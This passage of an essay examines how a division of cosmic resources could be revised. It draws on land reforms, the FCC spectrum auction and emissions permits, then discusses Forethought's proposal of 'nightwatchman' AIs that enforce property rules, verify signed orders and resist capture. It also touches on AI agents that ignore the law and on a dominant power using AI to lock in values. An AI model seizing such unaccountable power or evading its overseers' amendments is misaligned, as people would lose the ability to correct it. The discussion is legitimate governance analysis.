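These four reforms are famous but far from typical, and many others stalled in parliament. One difference between them probably matters for space. In Japan and Taiwan, most of the new owners were already farming the land as tenants, so the reforms changed who received the income but barely disturbed the work. Zimbabwe, by contrast, replaced the people who ran the farms. An authority that took a star system from B's settlers and gave it to A would be acting more like Zimbabwe, because A's members have never run it. It might lose less by leaving the settlers to run the machinery and giving A a share of the output, if A is near enough to use it.

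### Buying back the airwaves

American television stations occupied low radio frequencies that mobile phone companies wanted, because signals at those frequencies travel far and pass through walls. In 2012 Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) buy some of the frequencies back and sell them to phone companies. The economist Paul Milgrom, a co-author of the proposal for shrinking licences, led the team that designed the auction.

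The FCC began by offering each station a very high price to give up its channel, as much as $900 million for one station in New York. It then lowered its offers round by round. Suppose three stations serve one city and only two channels will remain there. The FCC offers each station $100 million, then lowers the offer. At $60 million, station X would rather keep broadcasting, so the FCC sets aside a channel for it. At $40 million, station Y does the same. No channel is left for station Z, so Z's price stops falling and the FCC buys it out for $40 million, even if Z would have taken $10 million. Z could not have got more by bluffing, because if it had refused $50 million, it would have kept a channel and received no money.

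A station that turned down every offer could stay on the air, but it had no right to stay on its old channel. The FCC moved the remaining stations onto channels closer together, a process it called repacking, so that the cleared frequencies formed one continuous block across the country. After each refusal, software checked whether all the stations still on the air could fit without interfering with one another. No owner could therefore block the plan by holding out.

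Finally, phone companies bid for the cleared block. If they offered too little to cover the purchases and other costs, the FCC reduced the amount it planned to clear and ran both auctions again. This happened three times:

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Price for broadcasters | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
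| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The bidding lasted from March 2016 to March 2017. After final adjustments, the phone companies paid $19.8 billion for 70 MHz, and most of the other 14 MHz became buffers between users. According to Cablefax, 175 stations shared the $10.05 billion, and the largest payment was $304 million. TVNewsCheck's *FCC* reports that 987 stations had to change channels, 957 of which had not sold anything. The FCC finished clearing the band in July 2020, within the planned 39 months and eight years after Congress passed the law.

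More than 2,100 low-power stations also had to move, according to the FCC. Their licences had always ranked below those of full-power stations, so the FCC could displace them without buying them out. At first they had no right even to their moving costs, but Congress added money for those costs in 2018. How much each group of stations received depended heavily on how strong its rights had been before the government considered reclaiming them.

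Repacking is also the nearest precedent for moving a settled population. A television station needs to reach its viewers, and it can do that on another channel. The billion digital minds in the earlier example might similarly agree to run on other computers if somebody paid for the move.

The auction worked because the frequencies were worth about twice as much to phone companies as the last group of broadcasters demanded, which left enough to pay everyone. Suppose a galaxy is worth 10 units to B and 25 to A. A can pay B 15 units in something else, and both come out ahead. But a review might find that A deserved the galaxy all along, and the galaxy may be worth 10 units to each of them. No payment would then both satisfy B and leave A better off, so the authority would have to force B to accept less, as Japan did with its landlords. Even with a surplus, the FCC got only two-thirds of the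 spectrum it first wanted. Clearing 108 MHz instead of 84 would have quadrupled the cost.

The United States plans to clear much more spectrum. Congress let the FCC's power to hold auctions expire in March 2023, then restored it in July 2025 and ordered the government to find at least 800 MHz for auction. At least 100 MHz must come from the upper C-band, which satellite companies use to deliver television programmes, and must be auctioned by July 2027. In November 2025 the FCC proposed clearing up to 180 MHz there. It had already cleared 280 MHz of the neighbouring band by offering satellite operators up to $9.7 billion to leave early, on top of their moving costs. About half was for Intelsat, by then a private company. The phone companies could easily afford this, since they bid $81 billion for the frequencies.

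### Permits that were never property

A government might try to avoid such bills by stating at the start that it can take a right back. Congress did this with the right to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and is released when power stations burn coal. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, each power station received allowances every year and had to give one up for every ton it emitted. It could sell or save any it did not need.

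Congress gave the allowances away because power companies would have fought an auction and because it could distribute free allowances in ways that won votes (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). But the statute (U.S. Code, *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*) calls an allowance a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and states that nothing in the law limits the power of the United States to end or restrict it.

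By the early 2000s, research had shown that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were killing many people, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted much deeper cuts. In 2005 it issued a rule that would eventually have required many power stations to give up two or more allowances per ton, at least halving what each allowance was worth to them.

In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the EPA could not do this. Congress had reserved the power to the "United States", not to the EPA (LexPlug's summary of *State v. Environmental Protection Agency*), so the agency needed another law before it could use the clause. Months later the court let the rule stay in force until the EPA replaced it, because removing it at once would have meant dirtier air (ELR's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008)).

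The EPA got around the ruling by leaving the old allowances alone and making them useless. Its 2011 replacement rule set tighter limits and created new allowances that companies had to use to meet them. The old allowances stayed valid under the old limits, but those limits no longer constrained anyone. The price of an old allowance fell from over $1,000 in 2005 to under $1 by 2012. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government can take away what it gives.

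Holders received no money for this loss, but existing power stations got most of the new allowances free, which made the change easier to accept. Those who had bought old allowances, or had saved them by cutting pollution early, lost the most. In space, the same method would hurt holders who had left their fuel unused.

The clause helped keep compensation claims out of court, but because it did not name the body that could use it, the EPA lost several years. A treaty that let "the parties" revise a division of galaxies could have the same fault.

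American broadcasting law has a similar clause. Since 1927, a licence has let a station use a channel for a limited time without owning it. The government still paid broadcasters $10 billion to give up channels. It could perhaps have refused to renew their licences instead, but stations have millions of viewers and much influence over politicians, and Congress made the sales voluntary. A clause of this kind limits what holders can win in court much more than what they can win from a legislature.

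### Free allowances in Europe

The European Union's carbon market works much like the sulphur market, with one allowance per tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies buy about 57% of the allowances at auction and receive the rest free (Dwyer, *Q&A*, 2026). The free allowances are supposed to stop factories from moving to countries with weaker rules. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts the total value of these free allowances since 2013 at around €255 billion, almost as much as the auctions have raised.

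In 2023 the EU agreed to end free allowances for iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen. Under the schedule set out in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), these industries were to keep 97.5% of their free allocation in 2026, 77.5% in 2029, 14% in 2033 and nothing from 2034. In exchange, importers of the same goods would pay a carbon charge at the border, so foreign rivals would lose their advantage.

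The slow decline is a form of compensation. The yearly percentages from 2026 to 2033 add up to 491%, so before other adjustments, a steelmaker would receive almost five full years' worth of free allowances on the way to zero. Other industries kept more. Refineries, chemicals, glass and paper have no end date for their free allowances. For industries at little risk of moving abroad, the end date is 2030, three years later than a 2009 law had aimed for.

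The schedule for steel and cement lasted less than seven months before the Commission proposed changing it. In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the carbon market an "existential risk" to important industries. In July the Commission proposed a slower decline that would end in 2038. Companies would have to invest the value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. The environmental group WWF estimates that the whole package of reforms would allow another 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

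Governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating that proposal. In November they provisionally agreed on a separate measure that would give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). Days later, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise on the main reform that included more concessions.

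European steelmakers can threaten to relocate, which American power companies could not do. A steelmaker can close a plant in Germany and supply German customers from elsewhere, but a power station in Ohio has to be near its customers. Holders of cosmic resources would often be more like the steelmakers, because a settlement that disliked a revision could send its people and machines to places where the authority could not follow.

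### What would be missing between stars?

The governments that reclaimed the most had power over the holders and owned little or none of what they took. MacArthur's officials owned no rice fields in Japan. Taiwan's new rulers came from the mainland, where their party had passed a similar limit on rents in 1930 but hardly enforced it, partly because many of its supporters there were landlords. King, in *Taiwan*, also thinks the migration from the mainland created some of the conditions for reform.

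An authority over the stars would probably have neither advantage. The holders themselves would set it up, and they would stand to lose from redistribution, as landlords do in a land reform. If defence is dominant, the authority also could not force a holder to comply.

Governments also knew who held what. Taiwan surveyed every plot of farmland before it passed the 1953 law, and the FCC knew the location and power of every television transmitter. In Japan, local committees listed the land to buy. Tenants, who wanted the land, held half the seats and knew which fields a landlord had quietly put in a cousin's name.

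Telescopes could supply part of such a record. Collectors around a star dim its light and give off heat, so a distant observer could eventually count the stars a holder had enclosed. The observer would find it much harder to tell how much metal was left, how many minds lived there or which of two allied value systems was in control. For those facts, the authority would have to rely on the holder's reports, and inhabitants designed to be loyal would have no reason to correct them.

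Reclaiming a right is also worthwhile only if the resource still exists. Radio frequencies are ideal, because broadcasting today doesn't use up tomorrow's spectrum. Farmland lasts for centuries with reasonable care. Regulators can't recover a used pollution permit, so they can change only the permits for later years. Starlight is like spectrum, because using it today doesn't reduce what is available later, but hydrogen can't be recovered once it is burned.

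Zimbabwe's land reform left the soil intact but lost much of what had made the farms productive. Skilled managers left, and banks were reluctant to lend to new farmers who could not offer the land as security. A departing holder could do far more damage by erasing the software that ran a galaxy's factories, though A could rebuild them from local material if it had the designs and enough time.

A means of payment may be almost as hard to find as an authority. Broadcasters accepted the phone companies' money because they could spend it in the same economy. A holder in Andromeda could buy nothing with money from the Milky Way, and goods would take millions of years to arrive. The buyer could send designs, discoveries or works of art by radio, but these might be worth little to a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything.

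A would be in a better position if it owned stars near B's, because it could offer those to B. That is another reason to give value systems shares in the same groups of galaxies.

The authority could also compensate B with time, as the EU does. If B may keep a shrinking share of a galaxy for a million years before leaving, it receives its compensation where it already is, and nobody has to ship anything. The authority would have to limit how fast B used its remaining share and refuse any request for more time. Refusing might be hard, since Europe's steelmakers, backed by several governments, needed only about half a year to get a proposal for four more years.

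## Can revision rules be built into the machines that settle space?

The steelmakers got their proposal because people run the EU's carbon market, and lobbyists can persuade people to allow another four years. The founders of a cosmic division could have machines carry out the schedule. An AI system already at the destination could transfer a galaxy on the agreed date, regardless of what the holder wanted. No official from Earth could arrive in time to do this.

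### Terms that enforce themselves

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution's goals stable for an extremely long time. MacAskill's essay for Forethought condenses their argument into four steps. First, a country's founders train an AGI to understand their constitution and to aim to enforce it. They then give it the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. Third, they store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. Finally, they periodically reload the original to check that the AGIs in use, which keep learning, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

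Storing the text accurately is probably the easiest part. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks. The majority will then be wrong about that digit about three times in a million, or about once in 100 million with five copies. But this also preserves any mistakes the founders made when they wrote the text.

Amendments complicate the last step, because a check against the original alone would flag a lawful change as corruption. The original therefore has to include an amendment procedure, and the check has to compare the current version with the original plus every amendment validly adopted since. If the founders leave the procedure out, the same four steps will enforce the first division forever. The check may also become less reliable as later AGIs improve, since an old system might not understand a much more capable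 successor.

Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would uphold it. That would require reading an AI's goals from its weights, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. If B used such agents, they would refuse to defend a galaxy that a review had awarded to A. *Law-Following AI 3* describes the opposite case, in which AI agents that ignore the law make it harder to believe any promise about how a country will behave after AGI.

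### What a nightwatchman would do

Unlike treaty-following agents, which would work for the holders, a nightwatchman would have authority over them. Forethought proposes one because punishing violations after the fact would fail in space. If someone conquered a galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and let somebody else respond. Enforcement therefore has to be local and stop violations before they happen.

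Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a nightwatchman, though Forethought would accept an exception for very slow probes and those that cannot replicate. The first probe that could win a race for territory or trigger a galactic disaster has to have one aboard. Nobody knows how capable such a probe would have to be. Sending nightwatchmen later would be risky, because a settlement might outrun or overpower them.

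At the destination, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody there could defeat it. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, which would have to share its goals or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate would also audit how the inhabitants used computers and other resources.

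The nightwatchman would block violations of property rights, attempts to build weapons that could destroy the universe, and the creation of astronomical suffering. It would also stop any outgoing probe that broke the rules against wasteful racing or did not carry its own nightwatchman, so every new settlement would get a copy from the one that founded it.

Settlers could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure, if Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl in return. From Earth, Earl could not tell what Andy's computers were doing, and news that Andy had cheated would take over 2 million years to reach him. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on the spot. If a review let B keep a galaxy in return for payments to A, nightwatchmen could enforce those payments too.

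Forethought wants these systems to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, is far below one. About 10 billion trillion stars are in reach, so each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be well under one in 10^22. Forethought accepts that nobody can build anything this reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might eventually make it possible. Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, but that proof could not show that the specification divided the galaxies fairly.

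The rule about property matters most for a provisional allocation. A nightwatchman that protected whatever each holder owned would stop A from collecting a galaxy that B owed it, just as it would stop a thief. Unless the code specifies how ownership can change, nightwatchmen would make the first division permanent.

### One order, from the vote to the handover

Suppose B holds a star system 1,000 light years away, and a review on Earth finds that A should have received it. An order to transfer the system would take at least 1,000 years to arrive. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of the voyage from England to Australia in the 19th century. The delay here would be about 4,000 times as long.

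Someone first has to be entitled to send an update. Forethought says updates should come from "legitimate authorities", but leaves open who votes and how. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online proposal for a similar system to keep the peace on Earth, would let a consensus of the world's major powers amend the system's duties or retire it. The rules would not name those powers. If they named the United States and China, those countries could keep their influence even when hardly anyone lived there anymore, much as the Vatican might if an old treaty still gave it great power.

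That is good advice for Earth, but a nightwatchman 1,000 light years away would have to identify the major powers from signals 1,000 years old. The founders would probably have to name particular offices and set rules for succession.

The nightwatchman then has to confirm that the order is genuine, which it could do by checking a digital signature. The authority uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from the text of the order. Every nightwatchman carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone has altered a word of the order, the check fails. If the orders were numbered, a nightwatchman could tell whether one had gone missing. Officials leaving office would sign their successors' keys, so a nightwatchman could trace the signatures back to the founders. If every keyholder died without naming a successor, nobody could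 change the division again.

A valid signature shows which key somebody used, but not that the vote was honest. The authority could attach evidence, such as a signed vote from each region, but the nightwatchman would still have to judge an election that took place 1,000 years earlier.

Carrying out the order should be simpler, since nobody in the system could resist the nightwatchman. It could record A as the owner, leave B's settlers in their homes and reserve the rest of the star's output until A's members arrived.

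Now suppose the authority splits after a disputed election. One half orders the transfer to A, and the other confirms B as the owner. If the first order to arrive counted, nightwatchmen in different places could recognise different owners of the same star. The founders could avoid this by requiring signatures from five of seven regional bodies. Any two valid orders would then have at least

5 + 5 − 7 = 3

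signatories in common, so contradictory orders could both be valid only if three bodies had signed both. After a real split, neither side would be likely to collect five signatures, and B would keep the star. A split would therefore favour existing holders.

The Earth-based proposal also considers having an American and a Chinese system oversee each other, but leaves open how they would settle a disagreement. Where the rules are unclear, it suggests the AI could simulate a chosen panel of people and follow whatever the panel agreed on.

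No order can reach a settlement beyond the event horizon. A settlement might also receive nothing because a transmitter had failed or the authority had collapsed. The authority could send a signed "no change" message every century to show that it still existed, but the founders would have to decide in advance what should happen if the messages stopped. The nightwatchman could keep enforcing the last rules it received, or transfer the authority's powers to a regional body if one was close enough.

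The machine could also try to predict what the authority would have ordered. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* discuss a related idea, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want after much more thought. One reports a common objection, that someone who had thought for 1,000 years might want things that seem alien to their present self. A holder who lost a galaxy because of such a prediction might find the decision just as alien, and would have nobody to appeal to.

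### Easy to capture or hard to correct

Forethought warns that a code that covers too much and is too hard to update could close off moral and social progress. If the code covers too little or is too easy to update, rogue actors will find a way around it or change it to suit themselves.

The seven regional bodies show how hard it is to avoid both problems. Suppose that at each review, every body has a 10% chance of being under the control of a faction that wants to seize everything. Suppose also that every body has a 30% chance of opposing a change that ought to pass. If these chances are independent, the results depend heavily on how many signatures an order needs:

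| Signatures needed | Chance that a seizure passes | Chance that a good change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 370 | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 35% |
| 6 of 7 | 1 in 160,000 | 67% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 92% |

Supporters of a good change can try again at the next review, but a faction that seizes everything might abolish the reviews. Over 1,000 reviews, the chance of at least one seizure is 93% if an order needs four signatures, 16% if it needs five, and under 1% if it needs six. Even with six, a good change would have a 98% chance of passing within ten reviews. That seems to favour a high threshold and frequent reviews. But if the same two bodies object every time because their members hold the territory in question, more reviews won't help.

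A waiting period could make a seizure of the authority easier to undo. Suppose a faction seizes the authority, orders nightwatchmen to give it every star, and loses power 50 years later. The restored authority immediately cancels the order. Both messages travel at the speed of light, so the cancellation arrives 50 years after the order everywhere in the Milky Way. If nightwatchmen wait 100 years before carrying out a transfer, all of them will receive the cancellation in time. The same wait would have to apply to any order to shorten it. The wait would have to be longer between distant galaxies, because the expansion of space stretches the gap between the two messages.

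The waiting period would also delay honest revisions by a century, so nightwatchmen would have to limit how fast holders used their resources in the meantime. Transfers of territory would wait, but warnings would need to take effect at once. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, Forethought wants every nightwatchman to know so that it can prevent anyone from trying it.

Forethought does not expect such warnings to be needed, because scientists will probably have discovered most of the dangers before any probes leave. That is plausible for physics, but there is much less reason to think that people will have worked out which values are right by then, and a provisional allocation is based on the assumption that they won't have.

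### Forethought's own objections

Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event and accepts that locking in a bad code would be a serious harm. It says people should therefore settle the final code only after careful reflection, even if that delays the probes. It also points out that other plans, such as filling the universe with hedonium or having a very wise AI make every important decision, would lock in more. That comparison is fair, but a code that protects the first division without allowing revision would still lock in a great deal.

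A second objection is that one bug could affect every settlement, because all the nightwatchmen would have power over the people around them. Forethought suggests using very different designs to enforce the same rules, but adding designs makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw. Suppose each design has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If every nightwatchman used the same design, there would be a 0.1% chance that all of them were flawed. With 1,000 independent designs, the chance of at least one flaw would rise to 63%, but a single flaw would affect only a thousandth of the settlements.

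Whether it is better to use one design or many depends on the danger. If a flaw let holders ignore revision orders, it would be much better for a thousandth of them to do so than for all of them. If a flaw let someone trigger vacuum decay, a single failure could destroy everything within reach, so one thoroughly tested design might be safer. Different designs might also interpret the same revision order differently.

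The third objection is surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought replies that enforcement could be limited to very serious harms, and that the amount of monitoring could vary. A few people avoiding their galactic taxes would not matter much, but checks against vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough. Enforcing a revised division would probably require more monitoring than Forethought's basic list, since the nightwatchman would need to track how much fuel and metal each holder had left.

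Forethought would not trust any government with this power today. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI that provably stays within a narrow remit, and says it would probably oppose the proposal if they couldn't. By December 2026 nobody had achieved reliable alignment, meaning AI that dependably pursues the goals its makers intended. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040* as including a cautious decade spent solving the problem. 80,000 Hours interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One section of the interview presents a hack of the AI company Hugging Face as a real-world loss of control.

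Forethought also suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to another. If most lives come after that point, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. Forethought acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering after the switch-off. Switching the nightwatchmen off would also remove the means of enforcing any revision within a galaxy, so a holder who expected to lose territory would have a strong reason to delay the revision until then.

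The founders could instead let the nightwatchmen's powers lapse unless voters renewed them, as MacAskill's *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends for major new institutions. But if the powers lapsed while rivals could still reach one another, strong holders might take territory from weak ones.

### Who would control the code?

A nightwatchman would solve much of the commitment problem. In the earlier example, B had a reason to attack while A was still weak, because A would demand more territory once it was strong. If a nightwatchman were stronger than both, A could not take territory by force however much it grew, so B could safely wait. A similar enforcer could have held China to its 50-year promise about Hong Kong.

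Growing power could still affect the division through the amendment rule. According to one critic, the AI Futures Project's plan would ban an AI training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. The critic objects that constitutions are supposed to limit what the strong can bargain for. If an authority weighted votes on the division this way, A would gain votes as it grew, and could use amendments to get what the nightwatchman stopped it from taking by war. Fixed votes would prevent that, but they could leave today's powers in charge of a civilisation even if almost none of its members belonged to them.

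A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is available as a last resort. If an AI prevented war, each side's bargaining strength would depend on what happened instead when talks failed. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they already own. That default wouldn't divide unclaimed space, so the AI's founders might have to settle some of the hardest questions about the division before switching it on.

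The proposal would have its AI block premature claims to space. Its example is an imaginary treaty from 1700 in which the other major powers gave England the whole Milky Way except Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. Such a treaty should have no force today, because the governments of 1700 did not speak for people now alive and did not know how much they were giving away. People could eventually say the same about whoever wrote the nightwatchmen's code.

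Whoever wrote the code would therefore have more lasting power than most governments have ever had. If nobody reached an agreement before the first capable probe left, whoever launched it could write the code alone. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that a single dominant power could carry out the four steps for enforcing a constitution. He also suggests that the American founders could shape the very long-run future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI enforces institutions based on their ideas.

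Dividing the work among several AIs would limit the power of any one of them. Under the Earth-based proposal, one AI could decide what action to take, another could check that it was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. But this would not limit whoever had the right to amend the rules for all three.

The founders could test an amendment rule before any probes left. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and studying the results after each increase. The reader counts about nine increases before people would hold their full shares of a Dyson swarm. In each round, the authority could order a real transfer from a holder who objected. If the nightwatchman obeyed the wrong body, or the holder found a lawful way to delay the transfer forever, the founders would still be close enough to fix the code.
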